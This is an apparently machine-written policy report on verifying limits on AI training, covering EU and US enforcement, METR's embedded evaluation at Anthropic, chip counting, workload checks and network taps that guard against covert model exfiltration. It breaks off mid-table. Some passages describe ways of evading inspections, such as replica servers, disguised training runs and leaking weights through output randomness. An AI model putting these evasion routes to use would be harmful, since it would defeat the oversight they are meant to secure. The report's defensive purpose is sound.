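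The duties on developers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect only on 2 August 2026. By December 2026 it had held the power to fine for only four months. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act's enforcement rules for general-purpose models give no right to enter premises. EU product safety law lets authorities make unannounced visits and enter business premises, and the Act extends those powers to AI systems, meaning products built on a model, such as a chatbot. The AI Office can use these powers when one company makes both the model and the system. They probably would not reach a data centre where a company was training a model it had not yet put on the market. The developer could also keep the finished model out of Europe and use it elsewhere. The Commission can therefore learn a lot about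 a model that a company wants to sell to Europeans, but it is poorly placed to detect a secret training run.

American states mainly require disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, along with evaluations of their most advanced models. According to Lawfare, these laws spare smaller firms by tying duties to annual revenue of $500 million or more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours.

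Neither law sends inspectors into a company. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is small for a company of this size. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, it pays for 100,000 H100s for five hours. California's protection for employees who report dangers may be more useful to the state than the fine, because an insider can reveal what a developer has left out of its published documents.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can force companies to hand over documents and give testimony. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. It reportedly asked for material on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC cannot punish a refusal itself and has to ask a federal court to enforce its demand.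 Because its legal interest is in consumers, it could establish whether a company had misled them about safety, but it has no training threshold to enforce.

### Desks and badges at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside safety evaluators work inside the company without waiting for a law. The evaluators would get desks and access badges, and would see the company's training and safety procedures (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). They could also publish their main findings, including what access they had or had not received, without editorial control. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed support within hours.

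In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had started work with access like an employee's. Anthropic was also using two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees had company equipment and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams did.

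Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to redact information in agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

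The first large result came out on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and the company's use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

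An outsider could hardly have measured this from published information. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

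Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report on 27 November. A week later the company declined to give the committee either the full version or the missing information. In its reply, White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Anthropic accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

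Critics doubted the arrangement from the start. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, because it had too few staff, Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR, and some METR staff had close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR itself had disclosed.

The November reports somewhat weaken the charge of dependence, because METR told readers how much Anthropic had removed and disagreed with the company on an important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR still has no authority to make Anthropic act on such a disagreement.

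Anthropic has compared METR's evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Both have desks and badges at the company they examine, and bank examiners' findings are mostly secret too. But bank examiners report to an authority that can read everything and order the bank to change its practices. No such authority reads METR's unredacted findings, so the redactions do more damage than they would at a bank.

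Anthropic has proposed a law that would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, with a rating and assignment system to stop them from choosing a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The company also aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, EconoTimes reports.

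### Auditors by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. They promised to have internal controls that keep their models behaving as intended, and to bring in outside auditors to check that the controls work. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but mentions no consequences for a company that breaks it. Companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the audit results private.

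The accord had no deadlines until a meeting on 3 December, when the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring one by signing a contract.

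The accord also deals with how models behave, such as whether they break into other computer systems, and sets no limit on training. An auditor could therefore do the job well without asking how many chips a company had used.

Breaking the accord might still carry some legal risk. Under the consumer protection law that the FTC enforces, a company that breaks a public promise can be liable for deception if the promise misled consumers about something important to them. The agency has used this reasoning for years against companies that ignored their own privacy policies. However, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the AI task force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*) and attended the December meeting where the companies agreed on their deadlines. He would have to decide whether to pursue companies for breaking the accord while the task force tries to keep them in it.

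## What inspectors would check in a declared AI data centre

Unlike an auditor under the White House accord, an inspector enforcing a limit on training would start by counting a site's chips, because their number limits how much computation the site can do. The inspector would then have to find out what the chips had been used for and whether the owner's declared training runs happened as described. Governments could begin counting chips with the tools they have, but the methods for checking how the chips were used are mostly designs and small tests.

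### Counting the chips

The closest existing practice is the American check on exported chips. BIS, which enforces US export controls, can inspect a foreign data centre to see whether the chips it licensed for export are still there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out how such a visit should work. Before the visit, the company would send its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors would pick chips at random, read their serial numbers and compare them with the company's database and the government's records. They would also photograph the equipment, recording the time and place in each image, and report any discrepancies.

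The comparison is only as reliable as the government's list. BIS's export records show how many chips a customer has received in total, not how many are in a particular building today. Data centres in one licensing scheme must keep inventories and report on them twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest BIS could require such records more widely and create a central registry of chips and their owners. Even without a registry, inspectors would notice if a building was far too small for the chips it supposedly held.

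Serial numbers are also easy to copy. A 2026 US indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, alleges that smugglers staged an inspection using non-working replica servers with the right labels and serial numbers, after the real machines had gone to China. The trick is simple enough that inspectors should plan for it whether or not the allegation is true. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to confirm who the company's representatives are, check the labels for tampering and make sure that the machines run.

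A stronger test uses a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each advanced chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the signature identifies the chip. A replica with a sticker would fail because it lacks the key. A genuine chip in another country could still sign the number for it over a network, so inspectors would have to disconnect the server from outside networks before the test.

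Visits take a lot of labour, and BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would not be enough. They describe several cheaper checks. In a video tour, an inspector tells the company's staff where to point the camera and asks for unscripted actions, because AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a data centre. Under a return request, the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. This would hardly disrupt the owner's work, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

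Inspectors can also estimate a chip's location from its response time. A trusted server at a known place sends a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 km away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the software would cost under $1 million and running the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. An owner could still distort the estimate by sending traffic on a detour, using an unusually fast private line or taking control of one of the servers. If somebody extracted a chip's secret key, another device could impersonate that chip.

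*Tracking AI Chips*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, ranks this timing method above both video tours and posted chips. CSET recommends using it to generate leads and sending inspectors to follow them up, but warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. In March 2026 a US House of Representatives committee unanimously approved a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

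These checks suit export controls, which mainly concern where chips are. A data centre could pass all of them while training a forbidden model. The checks also do not cover chips that were never registered, which inspectors would have to find by other means.

### Watching the chips at work

Once inspectors have counted the chips, cameras and seals can show whether anyone has moved them, as they do for nuclear material. Avellar and Grunewald would place each camera in view of another, so that one records any tampering with the other. Laser scanners could also form a boundary around the racks, so an owner would have to fool the lasers as well as the cameras.

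An inspector looking at a rack can see little more than that it is switched on. Inspectors could learn more from the owner's logs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they take, for billing. The H100 also counts its own operations, but its designers meant these counters for finding faults, and an owner could probably alter them through the chip's internal software. Inspectors would need to compare the logs with measurements that the owner does not control.

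Electric power is the easiest thing to measure. A large training run keeps thousands of chips near full load for weeks, and a meter can record that from outside the server hall. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. But a climate simulation can produce a similar pattern. A 2% meter error at a site with 100,000 H100s could also hide 2,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often power measurements would raise false alarms.

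Inspectors can recognise AI training more reliably if they also have data on network traffic, memory and chip activity. According to Ansari, software using such data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. If the same error rate applied at a site that ran 1,000 jobs a day, the software would misjudge about 50 a day. The test did not include attempts to fool the software. An owner could disguise a training run as other work, and researchers have not systematically measured how well the software detects disguised runs.

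Scher and Thiergart expect that it will be difficult to tell from outside measurements what chips are doing if a state is trying to hide it. They suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code, so that they can record what each declared program looks like when it runs. Inspectors then only have to check whether the chips are doing what the owner declared, which is easier than identifying unknown work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this kind of comparison using the electric current supplied to a GPU, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes. It covers reference recordings that are complete, incomplete or corrupt. An owner who could supply a false reference could make forbidden work look normal, so inspectors should make the recordings themselves.

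### Limiting the connections between chips

Inspectors could also restrict what the chips can do together. Chips that share a training run constantly exchange corrections to the model, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart propose letting a group of chips (128, for example) communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. Inspectors would need to see the cables and network equipment but not the code.

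Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and each exchange of corrections takes 200 gigabytes. One exchange would take about 44 hours over a connection of 10 megabits per second, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges. The same connection could carry roughly 200,000 words of text a second.

However, developers are learning to train with much less communication. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections. The sites training one such model, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Other research has cut the connection speed needed for large-scale training about a hundredfold, which would reduce the 44 hours in the example to 27 minutes.

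Slow connections also don't limit a run that fits within one group. At the speeds used earlier, 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by themselves in about seven and a half months, but would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵. The method therefore suits a high training threshold much better than a low one.

### Re-running a declared training run

If a developer has declared a large training run, inspectors need to know whether the declaration is true. Most current proposals for checking it build on the scheme that Yonadav Shavit published in 2023. The scheme uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can work out the file from the hash alone. The check has four steps:

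1. While a chip is working, its built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory and calculates a hash of it. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
2. The developer keeps a record of the run, including the program, the settings, the training data in the order used and regular snapshots of the whole model.
3. Inspectors take hashes from a random sample of chips. For each one, the developer must show which declared run and which snapshot it came from. If nothing matches, the chip may have been working on an undeclared model.
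4. Inspectors choose random segments of the run, each between two snapshots. They load the earlier snapshot, repeat the training on the recorded data and check that they arrive at the later one.

The fourth step draws on proof-of-learning, an earlier method by Jia and colleagues for showing that somebody trained a model. It lets inspectors repeat only part of the run. If a run has 1,000 segments, repeating ten of them takes 1% of the original computation. But for a frontier model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, even 1% is 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as a training run that the strictest proposal forbids. The check would take 1,000 H100s about a month and cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour.

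The inspectors also need somewhere to do this work, because they would be handling the developer's code, data and weights, which are its most valuable secrets. Shavit suggested using a neutral group of computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

A repeated calculation may also differ slightly from the original. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware and software. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat can try to exploit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes progress on this problem. Under fixed conditions, many systems for running finished models already give identical results each time. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek described software that does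 this for one of its leading models, reportedly with little loss of speed. Repeating a training run exactly across thousands of chips is probably harder.

Nobody has shown that the record is impossible to fake. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to detect code and data that a developer has designed to fool a partial re-run. Ansari also says the method needs more research, and notes that Shavit left developing secure and efficient versions to future work.

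Even a perfect re-run shows only that the declared training happened, not that the chips did nothing else. Suppose a developer says that a run kept 29,000 H100s busy for a hundred days, but the re-run suggests that sixty days would have been enough. The other forty days would allow another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer may have used its chips inefficiently, or it may have trained a second model. To tell which, inspectors need a good estimate of how fast the declared program should run on that cluster, which Baker and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem.

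### Network taps that neither side has to trust

Shavit's scheme relies on software inside the chip, which a hostile state could tamper with. Newer proposals put the recording equipment on the cables instead. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every link between the cluster and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the owner stored the traffic. Later, the inspectors would pick hashes at random. The owner would have to enter the matching data into a secure facility, which would re-run the work and check it without showing them the data. With 3,200 random checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an owner who had falsified one record in a thousand.

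Such a device raises the same problem of trust as the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk. A working draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, reports that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem by letting each side watch the other's equipment. The hashes travel to the inspectors as light in an optical fibre. A passive splitter, which contains no electronics, gives the owner a copy of that light, so the owner can confirm that only hashes are leaving. Their device also blocks hidden messages in the outgoing traffic by replacing unneeded details in each packet with random values and sending the packets on a fixed schedule. Both sides contribute to every random value, so neither can choose it.

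This would not stop the owner from training a secret model inside the cluster, but it would make the model hard to get out. The main gap is that the answers AI models send to users vary slightly at random, and the owner could hide data in that variation. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would largely close this gap. The owner could also send signals by faking hardware failures, but only at about a kilobit a day, so smuggling out the same model would take millions of years.

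The design also assumes that data has no other way out. Guards and cameras would have to stop anyone from carrying a disk outside or adding a hidden transmitter. Even a very slow leak might be enough if the owner only wanted a short answer from the secret model, such as the solution to one military problem.

So far the device has been tested only in a small software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A single link at the edge of a large data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built devices that clean up packets at that speed, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they say the design still needs to be tested in practice and attacked by security specialists. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network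 Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the initial cost of edge taps would be less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Taps on the much heavier traffic between chips would be harder to install.

A zero-knowledge proof might eventually remove the need to re-run any computation. It proves mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing anything else about it. Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang dispute that such proofs are impractical for the largest models. However, they acknowledge that no technical method for verifying training exists yet and that regulators rely on what developers report.

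### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart acknowledged in November 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research. But they thought that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often substitute for technology that wasn't ready, so governments with enough political will could start verifying an agreement soon.

The claim is convincing when the missing technology would only confirm something that a person can check on site. An inspector can count chips that have no location software, unplug a cable, or confirm that a building has no power, and guards can protect a server that has no tamper-proof case. But access to the building won't reveal what the chips computed last month. To learn that, inspectors need the code, the data and a trusted place to re-run them. An owner could hand over the code and data, but then the inspectors would have the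 secrets that the technology is supposed to protect. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, this kind of access prevents rivals from reaching a deal at all.

Ansari's ratings support this division. The taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms on a scale where "near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, and "speculative" means it is only a concept. The table adds what researchers or governments have done with each mechanism so far.

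| Method | Tests or use so far | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting a site and counting chips | US export inspections | Usable now |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Basic prototype on the H100 | Near-term |
| Recognising training from power, network and chip data | 95% accuracy on ten types of model, with nobody trying to cheat | Usable now with cooperative owners, near-term against evasion |
| Limiting connections between chips | No chips with such limits built in | Near-term with outside equipment, speculative inside chips |
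| Hashing all traffic at the edge | Software simulation at 39 megabits a second | Not rated |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Research protocols | Needs research |
| Tamper-proof counting of operations inside chips | No working prototype | Needs research |

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are also the least mature. Physical inspection is the exception, with the top rating for readiness, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audit Ansari discusses combines short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips, and continuous monitoring for deception. Its proponents say it is not yet feasible.

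How long the rest would take depends mainly on whether the chips have to change. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure counting inside chips, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* gives more than two years for a change to the chip itself, a few months to add a small controller to the circuit board and one to two months for a software update. On these estimates, adding equipment to existing data centres would be faster than changing the chips. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one tamper-proof monitor of this kind could be ready in less than two years. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, found in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy.

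Baker and colleagues tie their optimism to research progress rather than to a date. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. They expect that a determined state could get around these until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it, so they treat spending on verification today as a way to widen the political options later.

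This work suggests that governments could verify a shutdown much sooner than a limit on training. Inspectors with simple tools can confirm that chips are off. David (in Somerville) similarly argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres, and that better tools would let them reopen. Scher and Thiergart are therefore right that willing governments could act soon, but the agreement they could verify would stop medical research and customer service along with dangerous training. Far fewer governments would probably accept it for that reason.

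### How AI differs from chemicals and uranium

Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify three limits to the comparison with chemical and nuclear inspection. One is that the same chips have both civil and dangerous uses. A chemical inspector can check for a banned substance, but an AI inspector may have to judge whether a model's abilities are dangerous.

This difference is smaller than it first appears. Enriched uranium fuels power stations as well as bombs, and IAEA inspectors measure how much there is and how enriched it is, without having to judge what the owner intends. With a training threshold, inspectors likewise need to establish only the size of a run. But size is a poor guide to danger. Ansari reports that fine-tuning (training a finished model further for a particular purpose) typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. A developer could therefore give a 10²⁶ FLOP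 model a dangerous new skill with under 10²⁴ FLOP of extra training.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues for this reason that inspectors need to be able to examine individual pieces of work as well as totals. If they can confirm which model, data and code an owner used, they can run whatever tests the parties agree on. Baker and colleagues see this as the common core of most verification problems in AI, but accept that somebody must separately work out which technical rules make AI safer. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of testing models for dangerous abilities is still at an early stage. Inspectors could enforce a limit on size before that science matures, as long as governments accept that some dangerous models will fall below the limit.

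Pay is another difference. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives in industry than AI inspectors would. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits service to seven years, a rule that an AI inspectorate could avoid.

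Money alone could close much of this gap. Shavit's highest estimate was 232 inspectors. Paying each $1 million a year would cost $232 million, about half of the budget requested for BIS and roughly the cost of renting 100,000 H100s for seven weeks. Much of the work also doesn't require an expert in machine learning. Technicians can count chips, check seals and read power meters. Software would have to do most of the routine screening of computing records, because a large site may run millions of jobs a day. Avellar and Grunewald would also let accredited private auditors carry out many export checks.

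The jobs inspectors take after leaving the inspectorate are a harder problem. An engineer who had spent two years examining one company's training methods would be very valuable to its competitors, and the company would know this when deciding how much to show. A long ban on working in the industry afterwards would protect the company's secrets, but it would also make the job less attractive to the people an inspectorate most needs, and higher pay would have to compensate them for that as well.

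Finally, inspection methods for AI go out of date quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI abilities change in cycles of six to 24 months. The spread of low-communication training shows how a promising inspection method can weaken within a few years. Nuclear inspectors have had to adapt too, but after the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991, the IAEA took six years to approve the Additional Protocol, the length of three to twelve AI cycles.

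An agreement could let a technical body update the methods without reopening the treaty. The inspectorate could also collect evidence that can be re-examined as methods improve. Under the network tap designs, hashes taken at the time would show whether the stored data had since been altered, so inspectors could examine it years later with better software. This helps deter cheating, because an owner would have to fool tests that nobody had invented yet. But owners would have to store enormous amounts of data for years, and one might use a forbidden model for most of that time before a new test exposed it.

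## Finding undeclared sites and breaches that site visits miss

Checks on a declared data centre won't detect forbidden work done somewhere else. To find a hidden cluster, governments would have to rely on outside evidence, such as purchases, power lines, buildings and reports from people who know about it.

A request for a challenge inspection must name a place and give a reason for suspecting it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". One source of evidence rarely provides both the place and the reason.

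### From missing chips to an address

Sales records are a good place to start because a few companies make most of the chips and a few buy most of them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If a manufacturer delivered 50,000 chips to a company that declares 40,000, investigators know how many are missing and whom to ask. Baker and colleagues would also question the suppliers of other specialised data centre equipment.

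But a sales record identifies a buyer, who may have put the chips anywhere. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the main public dataset of this kind, does not track location and excludes smuggled chips from its figures for China. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s in one place could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours.

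Satellite images can show where an undeclared site is. Analysts can identify the substations, backup generators and cooling equipment around a large data centre in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A series of images also shows when a site was built. At the two sites the report studied, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, company announcements did not always match the activity on the ground. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. Infrared images may show whether a data centre is running, because constant cooling keeps its temperature steady through the day.

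Electricity records can reveal a large, steady load that the declared business does not explain. Smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. The table gives their ratings of each source for checking another country's compliance, at three cluster sizes measured in H100 equivalents.

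| Source | What it adds to a request | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | The buyer and the number missing | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | An address and construction dates | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not rated useful |
| Power monitoring | A load without an explanation | Very useful | Not rated useful | Not rated useful |
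| Black-market monitoring | A route that legal sales records miss | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | The purpose of the site | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | The purpose, and perhaps the exact room | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

Although these are judgments rather than test results, they suggest why sources work better together. Suppose one of 1,000 buildings hides a cluster, and satellite analysis clears 95% of the innocent ones. About 50 innocent buildings remain under suspicion. If power records independently clear 95% of those, two or three remain, few enough to inspect. The second check adds much less if both methods wrongly flag the same innocent buildings, as they would a legitimate data centre.

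### People who know

Smaller clusters leave fainter physical traces, but people still have to buy, install and use the chips. If each person who knows about a secret cluster has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95% for a project of 300 people and 18% for one of 20. A government would choose loyal staff for such a project, so the real chance per person could be far lower.

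Protecting people who report violations can raise that chance. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments could not dismiss, prosecute or otherwise punish people who report in good faith, and non-disclosure agreements would not prevent them from reporting. The protection would cover employees, contractors, suppliers and relatives. The draft also provides for anonymous reporting channels and asylum for those who need it. IAEA safeguards contain no such protection, so an informant depends on national law. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act.

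Paying informants may help too. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. This model suits companies better than governments, because a government running a secret project may never pay a fine that could fund the reward. A foreign government could fund it instead, but the other government may see that as paying its citizens to betray it. Iran has already complained about one such American offer.

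A whistleblower's tip can be both the strongest grounds for an inspection and the most dangerous to reveal. If only five people knew about a room, a request that names it may expose the source. Investigators would do better to use the tip to find other evidence, such as a delivery or a building permit, and cite that evidence in the request.

### The enforcement breaking point

In their July 2026 analysis, Koopmanschap and Barten asked how well such methods hold up as the forbidden activity needs fewer chips. They start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control, and divide the task into three sub-problems:

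1. Preventing escape means that no monitored site does forbidden work.
2. Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means that all relevant new chips go to monitored sites.
3. Detecting hidden capacity means finding the existing chips that nobody has declared.

They then sorted the measures in eight proposals into these groups. Four of the proposals set limits on training: those by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The other four concentrate on methods of verification. Counting the types of measure in each proposal gives this comparison:

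| Proposal | Training limit (FLOP) | Preventing escape (15 types) | Preventing acquisition (11 types) | Detecting hidden capacity (8 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Wasil and colleagues | None | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Harack and colleagues | None | 9 | 3 | 5 |
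| Baker and colleagues | None | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Scher and Thiergart | None | 11 | 6 | 7 |

Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, but only five protect whistleblowers. Two have no measure for finding hidden chips. The count slightly understates the attention to detection, because Koopmanschap and Barten list challenge inspections under preventing escape, although inspectors would also need them to confirm a hidden site. A longer list of measures isn't necessarily stronger, since one reliable register of chips could be more useful than several weak sensors.

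The enforcement breaking point of a measure is the training limit, or equivalent cluster size, at which the measure stops working. For satellites, Koopmanschap and Barten put it at about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. Above that size, a data centre has cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. The cooling for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Power records have similar limits. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, as do many ordinary businesses.

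The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single open analysis, in which software recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better. The figure also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that active concealment would hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they thought a cluster at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

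They also report that public researchers had located the sites of 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. This reflected limited effort more than a limit on what was possible. By 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity. The first percentage measures chips and the second computing capacity, but coverage has clearly grown. Most of the covered sites probably have owners who were not trying to hide them. Epoch AI also told readers, according to 404 Media, that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

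Researchers had traced far more of the chips, 15.7 million, to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, they attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound isn't very reassuring, because a million chips as fast as H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 42 minutes.

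Whether this kind of gap matters depends on the training limit. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but only three days to reach 10²⁴. Satellites could therefore provide much of the detection under the limits that Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre propose, but not under the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

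Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about finding small clusters. They expect governments to have all clusters above 1,000 chips under monitoring within ten days of the agreement and all those above 100 chips within a hundred days, mainly through mandatory reporting, sales records and inspections. This seems possible where owners fear their own government and the government wants to find the chips, but it is much less convincing if the government is hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave that case open, since they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's searches.

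### When less computation is enough

Better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so a training limit has to fall too to keep covering the same dangers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the requirement shrinks by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also found that estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

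The disagreement makes a great difference to inspectors. Take a model that today needs 10²⁶ FLOP, or 29,000 H100s for a hundred days. The table shows how many H100s would produce an equally capable model in the same time:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
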